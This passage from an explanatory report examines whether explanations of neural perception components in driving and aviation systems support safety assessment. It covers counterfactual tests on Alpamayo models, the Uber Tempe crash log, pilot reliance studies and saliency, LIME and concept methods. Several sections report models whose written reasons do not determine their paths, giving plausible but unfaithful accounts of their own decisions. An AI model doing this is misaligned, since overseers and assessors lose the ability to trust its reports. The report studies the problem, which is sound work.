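A direct test is to change the reason and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran this test on four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and the later Alpamayo-1.5. They kept the images fixed, replaced the model's own text with an edited version, and measured the average distance between the old path and the new one. One edit rewrote the decision, for example from nudging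 left to nudging right. Others negated it, swapped in a decision from another scene, deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Any change of wording can disturb such a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For comparison, they also measured how much the path changed when the camera images were blanked.

They tested three of the models on the same set of 349 recorded driving events:

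| Model | Path change after rewriting the decision | Path change after deleting the text | Path change after blanking the cameras | Scenes where the path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | under 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of the text, but rewriting the decision moved even its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, though, and the rewrite still moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres, so the text does have some influence. But deleting the text had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it, which suggests that the model can get most of what it needs from the images.

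Comparing the text with the path is not enough, as AutoVLA shows. Its path ended on the stated side in 89% of the scenes where the text specified left or right, so a reader would find the explanations convincing. But rewriting the decision in the text moved the path less than deleting the text did, so the text seems to describe the path well without doing much to determine it.

For both Alpamayo models, the stated direction, left or right, was correct about half the time, which is no better than chance. This measure may misjudge small manoeuvres, since a slight nudge to the right on a road that bends left could count as a contradiction. Even so, an assessor could not use the stated direction as a record of what the car did.

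These results don't directly contradict NVIDIA's 37%, because Manalu and colleagues describe the Alpamayo-R1 they tested as a version without reinforcement learning. Alpamayo-1.5, which did have this training, responded more consistently to edited text than Alpamayo-R1 but didn't follow its own stated direction more often.

Three other studies point the same way, with weaker evidence on this particular question:

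- As Manalu and colleagues summarise it, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compares models trained with and without various inputs. Planning could stay strong without the reasoning, and even without the images, but got worse without the background information supplied as text. The paper argues that if reasoning and planning are disconnected, people cannot reliably verify that the vehicle is safe.
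- Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. The predicted path often improved even where an annotator found the reasoning unchanged or worse.
- Chembu and colleagues gave 13 models 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes, and found that the scores were unrelated to the accuracy of the models' paths (a correlation of −0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 had the fourth most accurate paths but answered only 37% of the questions correctly, when guessing would have achieved 46%. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, so poor formatting may explain part of this. A comparison between models also can't show whether any one model's reasons caused its actions.

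Chembu and colleagues also ran a more direct test, replacing Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with contradictory ones, and the path did not change. But the test covered only one scene, so the smaller but real effect across 349 events deserves more weight.

Training can help. Foutter and colleagues built a critic that checks whether each step of the text fits the one before, from the description of the scene to the path, and used it as a reward in training. The resulting model was 1.6 times as responsive as a leading existing model to changes in artificial images of rare situations. They also show why passing such checks does not prove faithfulness. A faithful model will always produce consistent text, but so could a model that computes the path in some other way and adds a plausible explanation.

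### The case for system explanations

The doubts about written reasons don't apply to a modular system, where a log can record exactly what the planner received and what it did. An assessor has good reason to want such a log.

Hazards arise in the whole system, as Cima and colleagues argue. An assessor who knew everything about the detection network but nothing about the tracker could not say whether a missed detection was dangerous. The log would show whether the tracker kept following the object despite the missed detection.

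A trace can also locate the faulty module. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) calls for vehicles to monitor themselves in service so that engineers can analyse the data afterwards and find the functions and components that need fixing. It presents this as a research challenge, partly because monitoring produces enormous amounts of data and partly because the relevant information often comes from several components at once.

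Finally, rerunning the planner with altered inputs can show which perception errors matter. If the rule for climbing treated fixed-wing aircraft and helicopters alike, confusing the two would never change the advice, and a detection that scored each at 0.45 would be harmless. An error in the estimated time to collision, however, could delay the climb. An assessor can use these results to demand the most evidence about the network where its errors would do the most damage. But risk also depends on how often each error occurs, which rerunning the planner does not show.

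### Two detectors with the same explanation

To state the main objection, let x be the camera image and f the perception component, so that its output is s = f(x). Let p be the rest of the system, so that the action is a = p(s). A system explanation that starts from the component's output is built from s, p and a.

If a different detector f₂ replaces f₁, and f₁(x) = f₂(x) for a given image x, then s, the action and every explanation built from them stay the same. The detectors may have reached that output for different reasons. Making the explanation clearer, more detailed or more faithful to the planner can't reveal this difference, because the explanation doesn't depend on how the detector produced its output.

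Suppose one aircraft detector responds to an aircraft's shape, while another relies heavily on the aircraft's flashing light, a spurious cue. An applicant submits logs of 1,000 scenes, each containing one aircraft with its light on. Both detectors find every aircraft, so the system's tracks, advice and explanations are identical with either detector.

In operation, the light is off or hidden in 2% of scenes. Detector A still finds every aircraft. Detector B misses half of those without a visible light, and its overall miss rate is

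0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01,

or 1 aircraft in 100. Over 10,000 encounters, that makes 100 missed aircraft. The numbers are invented, but the assessor's problem would be the same with others. If the 1,000 scenes were a random sample of operation, a perfect score would suggest a miss rate below about 0.3%. Detector B's true rate is more than three times that, and only representative testing or a look at the detector itself would reveal it.

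Detector B's explanations also remain faithful when the detector fails. If it misses an aircraft, the system gives no advice, and the correct explanation is "no climb: no traffic detected". A false alarm leaves an entry that somebody might question, but a miss usually leaves none, so nobody asks why the system didn't act.

The objection holds only if the detectors' outputs match in every respect that the explanation uses. If the log includes confidence scores, lower scores might distinguish Detector B, though a detector that has learned to rely on the light could produce very high ones. The pattern of outputs over time can also give good reason to suspect the component, as when a track jumps across the sky or an object keeps changing category. In such cases a log can show that perception is unreliable, but not why or how often the problem will occur.

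### Models without a separate perception stage

The argument relies on a boundary between f and p, but a model like Alpamayo-R1 has no obvious boundary between them. The same network processes the images and writes the model's reasons, so those reasons may contain information about perception that a planner's log lacks. Whether they do depends on how the text relates to the path.

Foutter and colleagues define a faithful model as one in which each step, from description to justification to decision to path, depends only on the one before. In such a model, the images affect the path only through the text, so the text corresponds to s. Two models that both generate "pedestrian in the crosswalk" would have the same explanation, even if one responded to the person and the other to the stripes on the road. More detailed text would narrow down the possible models, as confidence scores do in a log,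 but it still would not show what in the image the description was based on.

In Alpamayo, the images can also affect the path directly, so the text may not even include what caused the action. The objection still holds, and the explanation lacks the main advantage of a modular log.

A model's written reasons can respond to what is in the picture, but its path does not always follow them. Manalu and colleagues took 425 cases in which one of three models had named an object as the reason for its action, erased the object from the image and ran the model again. In the cases they evaluated, the new text no longer mentioned the erased object as present or relevant. In one scene, however, Alpamayo-1.5 first gave a stopped truck as its reason to nudge right. With the truck erased, it gave a reason to nudge left, but its path stayed about the same.

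This is more evidence about perception than a system explanation alone could provide. But it came from changing x and watching the output, which is a way of studying the learned model and would work as well on a detector that produced no text. The test also can't show whether the model responds to an object or to the cues that go with it. A model that recognised pedestrians by their shadows would pass, because Manalu and colleagues chose an editing tool that removes shadows, reflections and glare along with the object, to avoid leaving signs that it had been there.

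### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the vehicle's recorded data.

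The system combined lidar (a laser sensor), radar and cameras to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its category, such as following the lane. Whenever the category changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path.

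| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None, not on the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
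| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the SUV |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully on its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system recognised an emergency. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits. It was designed to then sound an alert and slow the vehicle gradually instead of braking hard. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was travelling at 39 mph.

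This is an excellent explanation of why the SUV didn't brake earlier. The SUV had enough time to stop. At 45 mph and within Uber's limits on braking, it could stop in just over 40 metres, ignoring delays, and it was still about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. The log shows that the system never predicted that the object would cross in front of the SUV, because each time it reclassified the object, it discarded its record of a person moving steadily across the road.

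The log also shows a fault that engineers could repair without interpreting the classifier. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, describes how Uber changed the path prediction after the crash so that it keeps an object's earlier positions even when the category changes. Uber also removed the one-second delay. The log thus shows which perception errors matter. Confusing a bicycle with a vehicle was dangerous here because the path prediction discarded the object's earlier positions when its category changed.

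Many of the investigators' findings concerned the system around the classifier. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and traced several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system drove. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

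The log records that lidar data led to the labels "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and when, but not what in the data produced each label or why the label changed several times in about a second. The cause may have been the bicycle at her side, her angle to the sensor, or a lack of similar examples during development. The timeline is consistent with all three, which call for different remedies.

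The NTSB says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. This explains the path prediction better than the classification, because the NTSB also says the system could predict a path for pedestrians away from crosswalks if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, so it must have been able to recognise people there.

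If the SUV had displayed its reasons 3.9 seconds before impact, the message might have read "maintaining speed: vehicle in next lane". That would have been a faithful explanation of the system's action, but any classifier that produced the same label and position would have led to the same message, whatever had gone wrong inside it. A record of earlier drives might not have helped either. Uber's fleet had travelled that route about 50,000 times, but logs of uneventful trips contain little about how a classifier handles a rare sight.

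At the investigators' request, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the newer version would have correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and begun to brake more than 4 seconds before it. This is the company's own claim. The new software also included changes other than those to path prediction and braking, so the replay cannot show which change made the difference. It covers only one crossing and does not establish how the newer classifier would label another person pushing a bicycle.

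## When an explanation to the operator can reduce the risk from a perception error

The operator of Uber's test vehicle in Tempe was a safety barrier, meaning something that can stop a fault from causing harm, and that barrier failed because she wasn't watching the road. A pilot with an aircraft-detection display is also a barrier. An explanation could make the pilot a more effective one, even if nobody understands the network, as long as it helps the pilot catch errors they would otherwise miss.

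For an explanation to reduce the risk, the pilot first needs information that the network's error hasn't affected. If the network mistakes a cone for a helicopter, the message "climb: helicopter ahead" only repeats the mistake. The pilot could catch it by looking out of the window or at a picture of the object.

The pilot also needs time. If a collision is twenty seconds away and the climb takes eight, the pilot has twelve seconds to notice the message, check it and decide. The pilot must also be able to act, so an explanation doesn't help someone who can't reach the controls.

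The last condition is that the pilot follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes pilots more willing to follow all advice leads them to accept more correct advice, but also more wrong advice. Most of the experimental evidence is about this condition, and much of it is discouraging.

### The same detector with and without a pilot

Cima and colleagues grade each failure of Daedalean's detector as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, in rising order of severity, for both the pilot's display and the fully autonomous version:

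| Failure | Pilot advisory | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| System unavailable and reports it, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| System unavailable and reports it, aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| System unavailable without reporting it, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| System unavailable without reporting it, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
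| Misleading output that nobody notices, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Catastrophic |
| Misleading output that nobody notices, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

When another aircraft is on a collision course, the pilot's presence lowers the severity of misleading output by one class. The stated reason is that the crew may notice the malfunction in time and recover. A single missed aircraft on an otherwise normal display would probably count as misleading output, as would a false detection. The catastrophic rating for the autonomous version is based on one possible effect of a false detection, an inappropriate command to pitch down close to the ground.

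None of the ratings depends on an explanation. The hazard analysis treats the picture of the detected aircraft as optional, so it credits the pilot's own lookout instead. Cima and colleagues state that this assumes the crew stay as alert to traffic as they would be without the system. If pilots look outside less because the display is usually right, the hazardous rating is no longer justified.

A simple warning that the advisory system has failed makes a bigger difference than the pilot does. If the system fails with an aircraft approaching, the failure is hazardous when the crew don't know about it but only minor when they do. Once warned, they follow a procedure and look for traffic themselves, without needing to know why the system failed. But the system can report only the failures its monitors detect, and they seldom detect that it has missed an aircraft.

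### Why a picture exposes false alarms but not misses

Unlike a system explanation, the zoomed-in picture on the pilot's display comes from the network's input, so the pilot can classify the object by eye. If the picture shows a cone, the pilot can ignore the warning about a helicopter.

The picture lets a pilot check one detection without knowing anything about machine learning, but it doesn't explain the network. A pilot who sees an aircraft in the picture knows that the detection is correct, but can't tell whether the network responded to the rotor or to a flashing light.

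The picture shown to the pilot also comes from the same camera as the detection, so if the sun blinds the camera, the picture will be useless too. In an image from Cima and colleagues, a helicopter takes up a single pixel out of 12 million, and enlarging that pixel would show the pilot a coloured square. The view through the window is more independent, but the pilot may not find a distant aircraft there either.

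The system enlarges only the parts of the image where the network detects an aircraft, so the pilot gets no picture of an aircraft the network misses. Cima and colleagues point out that a miss may be more critical than a false alarm, and that justifying the absence of a detection is harder than justifying a detection. The pilot can confirm a detection by checking one small patch, but to confirm that no aircraft is there, the pilot would have to check all fifty or so tiles of the camera image, which is the work the detector was supposed to do.

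To explain why the system reported nothing, Cima and colleagues suggest showing where the network's confidence was highest, even though it stayed below the detection threshold. On a cockpit display, however, this would have much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Pilots would see some aircraft that they now miss, but would have many more false alarms to check.

Other information on the display can help pilots decide which tracks to check. The design uses different symbols for traffic from TCAS and traffic from the camera, and colours could distinguish positions that the network has just detected from those that the tracker has extrapolated. Pilots have good reason to look outside when only the camera supports a track and the tracker has been extrapolating it for several seconds. These symbols and colours are useful system explanations, but they too are available only once the system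 has a track.

### A worked example

Suppose that a detector meets 1,000 aircraft and misses 20 of them. The pilot's own scan of the sky catches 40% of those 20. If m is the number of aircraft the detector misses and c is the share of these that the pilot catches, the number that both miss is

m × (1 − c) = 20 × 0.6 = 12.

The detector also raises 50 false alarms, and without explanations the pilot acts on 20 of them. With explanations, the pilot acts on only 5. The numbers are invented, but they show how an explanation could improve one kind of error and leave the other alone or make it worse:

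| | Aircraft missed by the detector | Caught by the pilot | Missed by both | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 20 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Explanations, pilot scans as before | 20 | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Explanations, pilot scans less and catches 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 | 5 |

Avoiding 15 needless manoeuvres improves safety, particularly near the ground or other traffic. But the total in the last row could mislead an assessor, because the number of errors that the pilot fails to correct falls from 32 to 21 even though the number of aircraft that nobody sees rises by a third.

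This outcome isn't inevitable, because pilots might have more time to look outside if the pictures let them dismiss false alarms quickly. If they caught 50% when scanning, 10 aircraft would go unseen instead of 12.

Pilots may also reject correct detections. If blurred pictures led them to dismiss 1% of the 980 aircraft the detector found, they would ignore about 10 real aircraft, nearly as many as the 12 that both the detector and the pilots miss. An applicant therefore has to count wrongly rejected detections as well as wrongly accepted ones.

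The 40% catch rate has to be for the aircraft that the detector misses, which are probably harder to see than average. A small aircraft against dark ground, for example, is difficult for both a camera and a person to see. A pilot who spots 70% of all traffic might spot far fewer of these aircraft, so an applicant can't take the catch rate from ordinary lookout studies. The detector can be well worth having even if its explanations add no protection against misses, because even the worst row has far fewer misses than the 300 in 1,000 expected from a pilot who spots 70% of traffic unaided.

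### What operators need at different levels of autonomy

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three arrangements between a person and an autonomous system, and the useful explanation is different in each.

When a system is fully autonomous, no operator can step in. Authorities will probably allow such systems only with strong guarantees of how they will behave in a very wide range of circumstances. Explanations become useful after a catastrophic failure, when investigators look for the root cause and try to determine how far the problem extends.

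In the second arrangement, the system drives or flies itself but can hand control to a person. During a handover, the operator has very little time to grasp the situation, the reason for the handover, the problem the system couldn't solve and the available actions. Delseny and colleagues argue that the operator doesn't need to know the model's internal logic, and that explaining it may even be counterproductive when the operator must react quickly. Understanding the fail-safe strategy is more useful, meaning what the system is doing to stay safe and what the operator is expected to do next.

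This is a strong argument for system explanations, but it applies only once the system has detected that the operator needs to intervene. If the detector wrongly reports an empty sky with high confidence, the system will not prompt the operator to take over.

The third arrangement is supervised autonomy, where a person watches the system and overrules it when they disagree. Delseny and colleagues contrast a doctor reviewing a machine's diagnosis with a driver supervising a car. The doctor has to understand why the machine chose that diagnosis over the alternatives, so explanations are required. The driver has to see immediately what the car has decided and which object led to the decision, and a fuller causal account matters less. They suggest using augmented reality to overlay the detected threats and the car's planned path on the driver's view.

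An overlay like this could help when the car fails to detect something. If the overlay marks every object the car has detected, a driver who sees an unmarked pedestrian has a reason to brake early, whereas a plain view of the road wouldn't show that the car had missed her. The overlay helps only if the driver is watching the road. A pilot flying by hand gains less, because a pilot who has seen the other aircraft will avoid it whether or not the display marks it.

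### Experiments on rejecting wrong outputs

Radiology gives some reason to doubt that people stay as alert as before. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see the whole mammogram, so they had independent information. The experiment tested suggestions rather than explanations, so it doesn't show whether a good explanation would have protected them.

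Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heat map or a written explanation. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, but their accuracy did not improve (48.8%).

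In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people ten puzzles each, with various kinds of AI help or none. The AI was wrong on four of the ten. When it was wrong, people who saw written explanations rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option. This difference is suggestive at best, because it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055 across the four groups with AI help) and the two groups saw answers from different AI models. People without AI help solved only 24.6% of the puzzles, so many participants may have distrusted a wrong answer and still failed to find the right one.

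*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes an experiment closer to a real perception task. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 40 radiographers and 54 students X-rays of arms and hands, followed by a heat map and then the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray showed an abnormality. But a safety barrier has to work when the AI is wrong. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and participants seemed to notice that it was poor, since their trust in it fell during the study.

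*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, reviewing 51 studies with 861 clinicians. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases, even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases it had misclassified. About 60% of the reviewed studies had a high risk of bias, largely because few clinicians took part, so the six safety results are a weak basis for any general rule.

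Average accuracy can hide a drop in accuracy when the AI is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues report that 23 of 34 studies found better clinical decisions with explanations, though the improvement sometimes came as much from the AI's answer as from the explanation. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons were correct on 82.5% of brain scans unaided, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with an added heat map, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. In some of the studies with mixed results, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if they simply made clinicians agree with the AI more often.

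Written explanations seem particularly persuasive. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examines cases in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice. Participants without AI experience who read a text explanation switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. The analysis is only descriptive, but the gap of 3.4 percentage points means the text hardly helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

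Surveys of users would not reveal this. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text to visual explanations increased users' trust in the AI and their sense of understanding it. If an applicant reports that pilots found the explanations clear and reassuring, the assessor still doesn't know whether those pilots would reject a false helicopter detection.

### Explanations that did help

The best result comes from a verbal task, in which Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time. With only the AI's answer, participants recovered from 27.5% of its errors. With explanations written by the AI, they recovered from 47.5% and also agreed with it more often when it was right (89.2% against 62.5%). This raised their overall accuracy to 72.5%, well above the AI's 60%. Explanations written by human experts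 helped less, and participants recovered from 36.2% of the AI's errors.

A likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question, line by line. A pilot told "helicopter, because of the rotor" can't check that without a picture or a view of the sky. This also fits the case for the zoomed-in picture, which is persuasive only if it shows an aircraft. Even in the logic task, readers still failed to catch more than half of the AI's errors.

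Explanations can also counter the user's tendency to agree with the AI. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, the two studies with safety benefits used designs meant to do this. One deliberately added friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting arguments, as in a court. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people over-rely on an AI less when given reasons why it may be wrong than when given the usual reasons why it may be right. For a detection near the ground, such a message might be "helicopter, but the outline also fits a traffic cone". The pilot would need longer to consider this than a simple warning, which is a serious drawback with twenty seconds left.

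### Measuring the pilot's contribution

These percentages don't apply directly to a cockpit. A radiologist examines the same image as the AI, while a pilot has to find the other aircraft in the sky while flying and may be busy with another task. An applicant who wants credit for the pilot's lookout would need to measure how well it works with the actual display.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the clinician's final decision, then counting how often the decision changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. It also recommends reporting results separately for different levels of experience. Pilots don't normally record a first decision in flight, so it would be more practical to compare groups who fly with no display, with the display alone, and with the display and its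 explanations.

The test would need many missed aircraft. Distinguishing a catch rate of 40% from one of 20% takes about 80 misses in each group, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. If the detector misses 20 aircraft in 1,000, each group needs about 4,000 encounters. A simulator could insert extra misses, but pilots who encounter them often may learn to look outside more, which would make the barrier seem stronger than it is in service. The published experiments may have the same flaw. Their AI systems were wrong in 30 to 43% of the test cases, so participants had much more reason to doubt them than a pilot has to doubt a detector that has found the last 49 aircraft.

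### Directing the pilot's attention before a miss

An explanation could reduce misses if it told pilots when and where to look, before the network missed anything. EASA already wants pilots to receive timely information about unsafe operating conditions. A more specific warning might be "low sun ahead: small aircraft may go undetected". If such warnings raised the catch rate in the worked example from 40% to 60%, 8 aircraft would go unseen instead of 12.

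The warning would work even if the network detected nothing, and the pilot wouldn't need to know how the network processes an image. But engineers would have to find out, by testing or examining the perception component, that the network performs badly when the sun is low and the aircraft is small. If they were wrong about the conditions, the warning could direct the pilot's attention to the wrong part of the sky.

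## What explanations of the perception component can show

Engineers can look for a network's weaknesses, such as missing small aircraft when the sun is low, by testing it or by examining how it reaches its outputs. Anyone who claims that nothing can replace interpretability assumes that the second approach gives an assessor usable evidence. It does to some extent, since explanation methods have exposed faults that ordinary tests missed. But some popular methods produce convincing pictures that have little to do with the network, and finding one fault doesn't show that no others remain.

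### Covering parts of the image

The simplest method needs no access to the network's internals. To make an occlusion saliency map for a picture of a helicopter, an engineer takes these steps:

1. Run the network on the picture and note the helicopter score.
2. Cover a small rectangle with a neutral colour, such as the picture's average colour, and run the network again.
3. Record how far the score falls.
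4. Move the rectangle and repeat until it has covered every part of the picture.
5. Colour each pixel according to how much the score fell when the rectangle covered it.

In an example from Cima and colleagues, the network gives a helicopter probability of 0.91 with the rectangle in one position and 0.99 with it in another. The first region therefore matters more, but the network remains almost certain even when the rectangle is there. If the map's colours stretch to fill the scale, a drop of 0.09 can look as large as a drop of 0.9, so an assessor needs the probabilities as well as the map.

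Occlusion can also miss a cue completely. Suppose a network scores a picture at 0.9 if either the rotor or the flashing light is visible, and at 0.1 if neither is. When both are visible, a small rectangle covers only one at a time, so the score never falls and the map stays blank. An engineer might conclude that neither feature matters, even though the score depends only on those two.

### Following the gradient

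The gradient method measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Let f(x) be the helicopter score for image x. Near a particular image x₀, a linear function approximates the score:

f(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂f/∂x at x₀.

Each entry in w belongs to one colour value of one pixel, and its size indicates how strongly that value influences the score. Engineers can compute all the entries in a single backward pass through the network. Occlusion is much slower, because moving a 32-pixel square in 16-pixel steps across one of Daedalean's 512-pixel tiles takes 31 × 31 = 961 runs of the network.

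The gradient describes only tiny changes, however. Once the score has levelled off near its maximum, a slight change to any pixel makes almost no difference, so even the rotor's pixels may have a gradient close to zero. Researchers have developed several variants to deal with this and other problems:

- **Integrated Gradients** averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank baseline and the real picture, then multiplies it by the difference between the two.
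- **Guided backpropagation** discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the map look cleaner.
- **Grad-CAM** uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map of important regions.

### Approximating the network near one image

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME fits a simple model that only has to imitate the network near one input. For an image, it works like this:

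1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Create many variations, greying out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run the network on every variation.
4. Give the variations closest to the original the most weight.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's score from which patches are visible, using at most K patches.

The explanation is the resulting short list of patches and their weights. In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

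L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

The first term measures how badly g imitates the network f near image x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here z is one of the variations, z′ lists which of its patches are visible, and πₓ(z) is larger for variations closer to x. The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for a model that uses more than K patches, so K is a hard limit. A higher K usually improves the fit but makes the explanation harder to read.

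LIME can find the two cues that occlusion overlooked, because some of its variations hide both. If there is one variation of each kind and all four have equal weight, the best linear model starts at 0.3 and adds 0.4 for the rotor and 0.4 for the light:

| Visible | Network's score | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor and light | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Rotor only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Light only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
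| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The model identifies the right features, but each prediction is off by 0.2, and one is an impossible probability of 1.1. A reader who saw only the weights would think that the two features add up, when either is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful where the network is highly non-linear, and they suggest reporting how well the explanation fits, a figure that an assessor should ask for.

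Patches also cannot express some cues. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". An aircraft detector that relied on haze or overall brightness would pose the same problem.

### Concepts and other features inside the network

A heat map can highlight a rotor without showing whether the network responded to its shape, its texture or its contrast with the sky. Concept-based analysis tries to determine this by checking whether the network's internal values correspond to ideas that people can name. In *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, a doctoral thesis on perception for automated driving, Schwalbe (2022) uses it to check what object detectors have learned.

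To look for the concept "eye", an engineer collects a few images with the eyes marked, runs them through the detector, and records the output of a middle layer. The engineer then trains a small linear model to locate the eyes from that output alone, leaving the detector unchanged. If the small model succeeds, the layer contains information about eyes, and the model's weights describe how the layer represents them.

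Engineers can then test the detector against a symbolic rule such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". Fuzzy logic makes this possible by giving statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose that the concept model rates "there is an eye here" at 0.9, but the detector rates "there is an obstacle here" at only 0.1. A common formula for "if A, then B" is min(1, 1 − A + B), which gives

1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2.

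The low value indicates that the detector has broken the rule. Schwalbe reports that such scores exposed many errors and could also be used in a runtime monitor.

For aircraft, the rule could be "a rotor usually belongs to an aircraft". It could catch some missed aircraft, because a middle layer might respond to a rotor even when the final output contains no detection. If the middle layer doesn't respond either, the rule won't flag the miss. The rule would also fail to flag an error if both the concept model and the detector mistook a traffic cone for part of a helicopter.

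Finding a concept in a layer doesn't prove that the detector uses it. A related method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), addresses this by measuring how strongly a concept affects the score for a class, such as how much stripes contribute to "zebra". Schwalbe also checks whether a detector ignores things that shouldn't matter, such as a pedestrian's height.

Cima and colleagues describe older ways of looking inside a network, using aircraft detectors as examples. One method starts with random noise and adjusts the image until it gets the highest possible score for "helicopter". If the result contained a brand logo, engineers would suspect that the network had learned to recognise the manufacturer. But many different images can produce a high score, and researchers tend to publish the easiest to interpret. When Cima and colleagues generated an image for "background", it still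 contained a small object resembling a helicopter, because other detection boxes had influenced the process. They recommend using these methods as sanity checks, which can uncover faults but can't guarantee that the network behaves correctly.

Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious. In their 2024 paper on explainable AI (XAI), *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues describe it as a bottom-up approach that breaks down a model's exact computations, often into circuits linked to specific behaviours. The 2026 paper on a vision-based landing system proposes this approach for a perception component that safety clearly depends on. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) is about image classification, where the model only has to label a picture, so success there wouldn't show that the approach works for finding an aircraft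 a few pixels wide.

Schwalbe's experiments are closer to what an assessor needs because they used several modern object detectors and two realistic sets of road images. They show that engineers can apply concept-based analysis to detectors of realistic size, but they don't show that engineers can name every feature that affects a detection.

### Faults that explanations have exposed

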